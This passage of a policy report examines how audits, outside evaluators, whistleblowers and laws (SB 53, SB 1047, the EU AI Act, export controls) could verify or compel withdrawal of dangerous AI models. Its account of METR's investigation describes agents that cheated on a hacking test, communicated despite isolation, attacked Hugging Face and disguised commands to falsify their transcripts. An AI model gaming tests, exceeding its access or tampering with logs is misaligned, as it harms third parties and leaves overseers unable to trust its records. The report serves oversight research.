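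Attestation would almost completely settle the claim about the replacement, because customers could confirm after a rollback that the older model's exact weights were answering them. It would do much less to verify the other claims. A hash identifies only an exact file, so if the company slightly altered the withdrawn model and sold it under a new name, the hash would match nothing on record even though the model could do nearly the same things. The chip can also verify only what its own server runs, so the company could still run the withdrawn model on another server for a few favoured customers or its own engineers.

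Proving that a model is running nowhere would require accounting for every machine that could run it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes what this would take for treaties between states. Every powerful AI chip would carry an extra processor that can produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done. An international body would keep a register of chip factories, chips and data centres, and intelligence agencies would look for cheating.

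They list several gaps in their proposal. Someone could corrupt the factory, tamper with the chips afterwards, or stockpile chips that lack the extra processor. A government might hide a weakness in the design, as some people suspect the US National Security Agency did with two encryption standards. One remedy is to have rival blocs each supply a processor and to lock the chip if the two disagree.

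Inspectors would also take random chips apart, and the sampling formula applies again. If they examine one chip in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of examining at least one from a batch of 1,000 corrupted chips, but only a 1% chance for a batch of ten. Aarne and Petrie's scheme also needs its several other layers of defence because, by their account, a few compromised chips would be enough to break rules about how models are used, and a single one might be enough to smuggle a model out. The scheme is therefore better suited to stopping a secret project that needs thousands of chips than to confirming that a company has stopped using one model.

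Even a perfect system for reporting what chips are running couldn't show that the company had deleted the weights, because it wouldn't detect a copy stored on an offline disk.

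## What auditors, investigators and employees can check from inside

A company's own files record most of what outsiders can't see, including when a jailbreak report arrived, how serious staff thought it was, who kept access to the model after its withdrawal, and whether engineers went on using it. Even an insider would struggle to prove that the company had deleted the weights, because a deletion log covers only the copies somebody knew about.

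### The records an auditor needs

Five kinds of record would settle most disputes about a promise to withdraw a model:

- an incident log, with the time each report or finding came in
- severity decisions, with the evidence and the name of whoever made them
- deployment records, which show what ran on which servers and when
- access lists for customers, cloud partners and staff
- notices to the board of directors

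The incident log matters most, because it would show the occasions when a company met its own trigger and did nothing.

Outsiders know little about what companies log. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published documents that cover incident response, and a company without a published framework may still have internal procedures. OpenAI told the institute that it had escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call, and could roll back a model worldwide. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it could complete a rollback within 12 hours, had tested one in the past year, and had a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. These are the companies' own answers to a survey,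 but an auditor could ask for the record of Z.ai's test and check how long the rollback took.

The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI comes close to specifying an audit file. Companies that sign it must report a serious incident's timeline, chain of events, root cause and corrective actions, and keep the documentation for at least five years.

### One incident, followed through the files

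Suppose a company has made the hypothetical promise described earlier. If a jailbreak yields working nerve agent instructions, the company has 24 hours to block it and, if it can't, another 12 hours to end all outside access.

A researcher reports such a jailbreak at 9 a.m. on Monday. The company installs a filter at 8 a.m. on Tuesday and closes the case. At 10 a.m. on Wednesday the researcher reports that a reworded prompt gets the same instructions. The company withdraws the model at noon on Thursday and announces that it has kept its promise. An auditor would request the following.

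| Step | Request | What it should settle | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's report | The log entry and the original message | When the 24 hours began | The researcher's own copy |
| Severity decision | The rating, any earlier ratings, and the evidence | Whether the trigger applied | A chemist's opinion of the model's reply |
| Tuesday's filter | The change record and the test results | Whether the filter stopped the jailbreak or only one wording of it | Reworded prompts, tried on the same setup |
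| Thursday's withdrawal | Deployment records and request logs, including those of cloud partners | When the last outside request succeeded | An independent monitor's record |
| After the withdrawal | Access lists, with every exemption | Whether any customer kept access | Request logs for the exempted accounts |
| Board notice | The notice and the minutes | What the directors knew, and when | The incident log |

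Whether the company kept its promise depends on whether Tuesday's filter really blocked the jailbreak. If it didn't, the company had to withdraw the model by 9 p.m. on Tuesday and was 39 hours late. If it did, and the reworded prompt counts as a new jailbreak, the deadline was 10 p.m. on Thursday and the company was ten hours early. Even with perfect records, an auditor couldn't tell which reading is right, because the promise doesn't define "block". Unless someone defines it before the incident, the auditor has to decide what the company promised.

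The auditor also has to look for incidents that are missing from the log or that staff rated too low. One way is to find serious incidents in messages to the reporting address, customer complaints and interviews, and check whether each has a log entry.

Random sampling of the log can easily miss reports that staff misrated. If staff rated 200 reports as below the trigger and got four of them wrong, an auditor who rereads 20 at random has only about a 35% chance of finding any of the four. Rereading the 40 reports that staff rated just below the trigger would probably work much better, but the auditor needs the whole log to identify them.

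### What Anthropic's reviews cover

One of Anthropic's two standing arrangements for outside review is in version 3.4 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the framework's main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the company published a risk assessment on time and sent it to the board, but would not judge whether Anthropic was right to conclude that a model should stay on sale. The reviewer also can't check compliance with a duty to withdraw a released model, because the framework no longer contains one. Anthropic does not promise in the policy to publish the result of the review.

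The other arrangement, for the Risk Reports that Anthropic issues every three to six months, does cover their substance. A reviewer receives the report with only legally necessary redactions, and comments on the reasoning, the overall level of risk and the redactions in the public version. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

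Full review is required only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Anthropic defines a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model would not count as highly capable merely because it helps novices build a biological weapon after a jailbreak.

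The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but it had not yet done so, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter post about the August 2026 report.

The reviews have been more frequent than these conditions suggest, and they have not been lenient. METR (2026) examined the part of the February report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automated research. Anthropic gave METR non-public material, and METR then updated its review to reflect changes it expected the company to make. In the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The policy did not oblige Anthropic to restrict a model as a result.

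METR published reviews of two sections of the August report on October 20 and November 5. That pace suits a periodic report, but in the imagined nerve agent case it would be too slow for anything except a check long afterwards.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

An investigation starts from a particular event, so it should suit an incident better than a periodic review. The best test of this so far came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

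OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, plus the contents of a message board the agents had improvised. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. From this they established that roughly 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been trying to cheat on a hacking test, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

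The investigators planned to stay two days. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in their draft reports, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much larger set. They then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. By this test, the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If they had left after two days, they would have had about a fifth of the transcripts and no good way to know what was missing.

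Some of the evidence was also suspect because the agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised commands as different ones. Every case METR found was a small experiment and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out more successful tampering. An auditor who relies on logs of a model's actions has to consider whether the model could have altered them.

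The agreement with OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions and to the period from June 26 to July 13. It excluded:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach extended
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the engagement. METR could say whether it thought important material was missing, and it reported no important redactions beyond those it had marked.

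METR's seven questions excluded the ones that are important for checking a promise to restrict or withdraw a model. On July 4, the agents' traffic caused an outage in the internal software store they were misusing. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day and paused some evaluations. On July 6 it switched to a fresh copy of the store, which wiped the messages the agents had left there. On July 7 it approved a restart, and within four days the new batch of agents was attacking Hugging Face. The excluded questions include who approved the restart and what that person knew about the earlier behaviour. METR also saw only one transcript from before the wipe. Copying the old store before replacing it would have preserved much of the evidence.

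About 5% of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public, though OpenAI had turned off its cyber classifiers for the test. The seven questions also did not include whether the attack should have led OpenAI to restrict the public version.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the allegation is even partly right, METR's terms kept METR from examining most of the incidents.

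METR published its findings 44 days after the last meaningful attack. It had earlier proposed a fuller investigation that would trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and judge whether the planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to publish the basic facts sooner. Fable 5 was back on sale 19 days after its shutdown, so even a narrower inquiry could easily finish after a company has restored the model.

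### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who already work inside a company could start sooner and see problems that a test of the finished model misses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, also points out that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

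In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. On September 29, the leaders of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they promised to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". An evaluator typically studies what models can do or tend to do, whereas an auditor would compare the company's conduct with its promises. Because either one satisfies the accord, a company can comply without letting anyone audit its conduct.

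Anthropic acted first. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and covers four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site assessment of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings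 of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Critics quickly pointed out that this was not what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of the four evaluators but argued that they have far less access than employees do. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

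The Slack restriction matters a good deal for a withdrawal promise, because messages between the people who made the severity decision may contain a different reason for leaving a model on sale than the official one.

A bigger gap is that all four assignments at OpenAI concern models in training or internal use, and none covers jailbreaks of released models or decisions to restrict them. Covering these wouldn't require a new kind of institution. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them in public reports. One claim could be that no incident in the past quarter met the company's trigger for withdrawal, which would give the evaluator a reason to ask for the incident log.

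Companies can decline voluntary schemes such as embedded evaluators, but Illinois law SB 315 will require the companies it covers to undergo annual audits from 2028. The first audits are still more than a year away. If auditors measure a company against its own framework and that framework has no withdrawal clause, they will have no withdrawal commitment to test.

The table compares the arrangements that have produced results or begun work on published terms.

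| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Timing | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's annual compliance review | Enough to check procedures | Anthropic commissions it | About once a year | None promised |
| Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | The report with only legal redactions, and some answers to questions | No financial interest in Anthropic; the Trust approves the reviewer | Comments requested within 30 days | Yes, except confidential information |
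| METR's Hugging Face investigation | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied, and nine researchers | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | Began 16 days after the last meaningful attack | Yes, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR inside Anthropic | Employee-like | Anthropic's criteria rule out equity in the company | Since October 2026 | Yes, for its risk assessments |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Selected models and records, and approved staff | OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts and cooling-off periods | Four months | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |

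None of these arrangements explicitly gives the outsiders power to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. They can identify problems and, in most cases, report them publicly, but the company, or someone with legal authority over it, decides what to do.

### What employees can report

Employees can notice a breach before any outsider does, since some of them will have worked on the incident. At Anthropic they can report possible violations of the safety framework anonymously or under their own names. Reports can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, employees must be able to send it to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate reports, protect the people who make them from retaliation, and not use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff raising safety concerns in public.

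Anthropic's channel for employee reports is decent but has two limits. First, the board gets quarterly updates, so directors might not hear about a report for three months unless the company has already confirmed it and found a material safety risk. Even then, the company doesn't have to tell the public. Second, the channel is for violations of the framework, and leaving a dangerous model on sale is no longer a violation in itself. An employee could report only a missed procedure or a misleading Risk Report.

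Talking to evaluators is riskier. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedded assessors. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. But an employee deciding whether to tell an evaluator about an ignored jailbreak may stay quiet after reading about the dismissals. Some laws protect whistleblowers, but mostly when they report to particular officials.

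OpenAI's terms limit what evaluators can do with such a conversation anyway. As Mowshowitz quotes them, Apollo can't publish something it learned from staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. So without that attestation, Apollo could publish a tip that the company had missed its deadline only if it also obtained the records.

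### Confidentiality, money and staffing

Companies have real reasons not to open their files to outsiders. Anthropic says some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Every outside organisation with access is also another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

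The usual answer to confidentiality concerns is to let evaluators see the secret material, preferably on the company's premises, and publish only their conclusions. Apollo's agreement allows OpenAI to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. This seems a reasonable compromise for research on how a model was trained. Confidentiality is a much weaker objection to checking a withdrawal promise, because the facts that matter are mostly times and names. An auditor could state, without revealing any of the jailbreak, that the company received a qualifying report on Monday morning and ended access 39 hours late.

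Evaluators' dependence on the company is harder to remove. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against evaluators having other significant business with the company they evaluate. Anthropic acknowledges that the funding standards aren't settled, and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. METR can probably afford to do this, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

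Evaluators with independent funding still need companies to invite them in. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but the same pressure will exist whenever a company can choose whether to let investigators back in.

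Inspection teams can also be too small for the amount of material. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He sells security services, so he isn't neutral, but METR's experience supports him. Three people who work eight hours a day for six days have less than seven minutes for each of 1,300 transcripts, and many of those ran to millions of tokens. METR therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do much of the reading. This made the job possible, but METR found that the model made errors and too readily adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

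Companies can spread the work among several organisations, as Anthropic and OpenAI have started to do. They can also ask for checks that take less work. Judging whether a training run has produced a deceptive model may take a specialist team months. A chemist and someone who can read deployment logs could probably check the nerve agent case in a week or two, as long as the company had kept the logs.

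## Who can compel a withdrawal, and at what penalty

If an auditor finds that a company ended access to a model 39 hours late, the finding changes little unless somebody can act on it. Governments have three powers that might help. They can enforce a promise by making the company keep it or pay for breaking it. They can punish a company for a false statement, such as claiming to have kept a promise it broke. They can also order a withdrawal, regardless of what the company promised.

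California can enforce companies' promises and punish false statements about them. But if a company's framework has no withdrawal clause, there is no promise to enforce, and a company that keeps quiet about an incident makes no false statement. Only an order works in both cases. The European Union can order a withdrawal, and the US government brought one about in June 2026 with an export control.

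### How California made frameworks binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies most strictly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping control.

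The duty to comply makes a voluntary promise in a company's framework legally binding. If the framework contained the nerve agent promise from the earlier example, and the company withdrew the model 39 hours late, California's attorney general could sue. But SB 53 doesn't require a framework to contain such a promise. The company has to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but the response need not include withdrawal.

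The company also chooses which document SB 53 applies to. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its voluntary safety policy. If Anthropic restored its old withdrawal clause to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the attorney general probably couldn't enforce the clause under SB 53.

The ban on false statements is broader, because part of it isn't limited to the compliance document. Under that part, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy might therefore break the law, unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

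A company can also change the promise. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change with a justification but, as Zhu points out, doesn't require it to list what it changed. A company that dropped a withdrawal clause during an incident could publish the new text weeks later. SB 53 doesn't specify which version would bind the company in the meantime.

Under SB 53, the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a model left on sale 18 days too long could be one violation or 18. It also gives the attorney general no power to have a model taken down, though it leaves remedies under other laws intact.

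### What companies must report, and who may speak up

Companies must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
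- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require that harm has already happened. The Fable 5 jailbreak would not have qualified, and neither would the hypothetical nerve agent jailbreak until somebody used it. The public wouldn't see a report anyway, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

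SB 53 protects employees who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger, but only if their job involves managing the risk of critical incidents and they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. These provisions do not protect an engineer who tells an outside evaluator about an ignored jailbreak. If a protected employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

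### The shutdown duty that California dropped

California had nearly gone further with *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a large model. This meant stopping the training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

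Developers would also have had to describe in detail the conditions for shutting a model down, and write their rules clearly enough for a third party to easily tell whether they had followed them. This would have helped in the nerve agent example, where the auditor couldn't decide whether the company was late because nobody had defined "block". Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to be able to shut down a customer's training or use of a model, which might have helped when a developer no longer cooperated.

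The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe but wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of the technology, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*.

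The same analysis proposed a much weaker shutdown clause for SB 53. It would have required a developer to disclose whether it could promptly shut down the copies of a model that it owned and controlled, and a developer could have complied by disclosing that it could not. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the July text was still the current version in August, and legislators amended it twice in early September.

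The enacted law doesn't contain the disclosure duty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (September 2025) lists how legislators had narrowed the bill. They removed independent audits and whistleblower protection for contractors, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list includes simpler disclosure requirements but not the loss of the shutdown clause, so a reader would have to compare the two texts to notice it.

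The clause probably wouldn't have achieved much, because it may not have covered the copies that cloud partners run. The loss of SB 1047's requirement to state the conditions for a shutdown matters more, because outsiders could have checked whether those conditions had been met. One late change did strengthen SB 53. The July text required companies to "implement" their frameworks, and the final version also requires them to comply with those frameworks.

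California has since returned to the idea of shutdown. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Newsom signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents.

### The first alleged breach

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage by such a model, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

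OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point. It also said it had no definitive test for such independence and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and OpenAI does not seem to have been penalized for the release.

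The dispute was about a release, but the same argument would arise over a withdrawal. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so a company that writes a vague one has an advantage if accused of a breach.

### California's case against OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was far more serious, but SB 53 seems not to have applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Nobody was hurt, and the deception category requires evidence of a greater catastrophic risk. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 might have covered the attack, because it included loss of control that damaged property and didn't require deception to increase the risk.

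OpenAI called for a stronger law that August, after lobbying against the bill in 2025. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who suspects that tougher rules would also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

Attorney General Rob Bonta used other laws instead. He opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. OpenAI answered that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

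The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. If this theory succeeds, a company could be liable for leaving a dangerous model running even if its framework included no promise to withdraw it.

Unlike SB 53, the Unfair Competition Law also lets a court issue injunctions. A judge could in principle order a company to stop offering a model, but no California court is known to have done so for a leading AI model. The lawsuit concerns how OpenAI tested its models, so any injunction would most likely require safer testing.

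The case also shows how slow this route is. Bonta sued 126 days after the last meaningful attack, and a judgment could take years. He wasn't slow for such a case, but a model with a dangerous flaw could do a lot of harm in that time.

Bonta has been trying to build the expertise he would need for more of these cases. Hirst and Hossain, writing for the law firm Jenner & Block, report that his office plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The office will still depend heavily on outside reports. AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* reports Bonta as saying that Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

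A company may still face a case after it stops the conduct. Speaking to Reuters about xAI's sexualised images, Bonta said that a company isn't forgiven for what it has done just because it stops, according to Mediafax's Romanian report, *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. That is fair to the victims, but a company has less reason to stop early if doing so earns it no leniency.

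State laws may not last in their present form. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and President Trump has signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws.

New York's equivalent, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The legislature first passed fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, but the governor negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million. Neither version lets an official simply order a model off the market.

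### The European Commission's power to order a withdrawal

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply, so in practice the request works as an order.

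The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as stopping further supply, and recall as taking the system out of service or disabling it for those who already have it. The same meanings presumably apply to models. Switching off a hosted model in effect does both. The Commission's power covers only the EU market, so a company could block users there and keep offering the model everywhere else.

A full case might go like this:

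1. The Commission demands documents and information from the company.
2. It evaluates the model, if necessary with independent experts and access to the model itself.
3. It discusses the problem with the company, which can offer to fix it. The Commission can make those offers legally binding.
4. It requests a restriction, withdrawal or recall.
5. If the company refuses, the Commission sends its preliminary findings, hears the company's defence and decides on a fine.

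The discussion in the third step is optional, so the Commission could act faster by skipping it. But the Act sets no deadline for any of these steps, and a cautious regulator that expects to defend its decision in court will probably take months.

The third step also offers a way to enforce a promise. A company under investigation could offer to withdraw its model if a particular jailbreak isn't fixed within 24 hours. Once the Commission made that commitment binding, the company could no longer drop it by editing its framework.

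The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the company ignores a request under Article 93, breaches the Act's duties for general-purpose models, or gives false or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. The Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026, and there is no public sign that it has used Article 93 against any model.

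The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, includes a withdrawal clause. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they promise to take appropriate measures, which include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model "as necessary". Under the five-part test used earlier, the clause names an action and a trigger, but it sets no deadline, lets the company decide what counts as acceptable, and allows broad exceptions through the words "as necessary".

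On paper, that is no firmer than a typical company framework. But the Commission receives each signatory's framework and must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The code also calls for earlier reports than SB 53 does. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone has been injured.

### Export controls as an emergency power

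The US Commerce Department issued the only government order that has taken a leading model off the market. The June directive took effect immediately, as Anthropic explained at the time. It required no finding that the company had broken a promise or misled anyone.

Commerce's controls on commercial technology normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which a wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. The criminal fine looks similar to California's, but it could add up much faster. If each foreign user's access counted as a separate violation, 1,000 users would expose the company to up to $1 billion in criminal fines. The risk of prison could also deter executives who would treat a fine as a business expense.

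Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the usual court review of government agencies. This lets the government act quickly but makes mistakes harder to correct, especially when an order gives no reason, as happened in June.

Export law is also a poor fit for many dangers. It concerns who receives a technology, which might help against foreign spies, but it does little about an American who wants to build a weapon or about a model that breaks into other companies' systems on its own.

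Anthropic has asked for rules that apply equally to all leading developers, and for a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in AI releases. It has an obvious interest in this, because it lost sales that its competitors kept. But a company that disagrees with the order is right to ask what the standard is. Without one, other companies can't tell which findings would lead to the same treatment.

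Anthropic also promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks. If it does, officials who can stop a model will no longer have to rely on a chance remark by another company's chief executive to learn about them.

### Deception law and customer contracts

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against deceptive business practices. A promise to withdraw a dangerous model could be deceptive if it would mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The promise doesn't have to be a contract. The clearest case would be a company that advertised the promise after deciding to ignore it.

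Reuters' *California AG issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, and calls the investigation the first official US enforcement action to deal with rogue agents. Attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, have also asked OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face attack.

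Deception law is a weak way to secure withdrawals because it targets the mismatch between a company's words and its conduct, which the company can usually end by deleting the promise while it keeps selling the model. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first offence, though it can if the company breaks an earlier FTC order. A settlement can go further, as in 2021, when the photo app company Everalbum agreed with the FTC to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

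Customers could try to enforce a withdrawal promise, but only if it is part of their contract, and publishing a safety framework on a website doesn't automatically make it so. Software contracts also commonly limit what a customer can recover, often to about a year's fees, and people harmed by a dangerous model may never have been customers. SB 1047 would have invalidated contract terms that waived or shifted liability for violations of the bill.

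Most customers also have reason to oppose a withdrawal, because a business that has built a product on a model wants it to keep working. A developer is therefore more likely to face a contractual penalty for withdrawing a model than for leaving it up, unless the contract has the emergency exception that O'Brien and colleagues recommend. A few buyers might bargain for a withdrawal clause. A government or a cloud company could refuse to buy or resell a model without one, and would be large enough for the developer to take the demand seriously.

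The table compares what each source of law can do.

| Source of law | Who acts | Enforce the company's promise | Punish a false statement | Order a withdrawal | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Yes, if it is in the compliance framework | Yes | No | $1 million per violation |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | California's attorney general | Yes | Yes | Through a court | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
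| California's Unfair Competition Law | Mainly the attorney general | Indirectly | Yes | Through a court; untested for leading models | $2,500 per violation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes, once it has made a commitment binding | Yes, in answers to its requests for information | Yes, within the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
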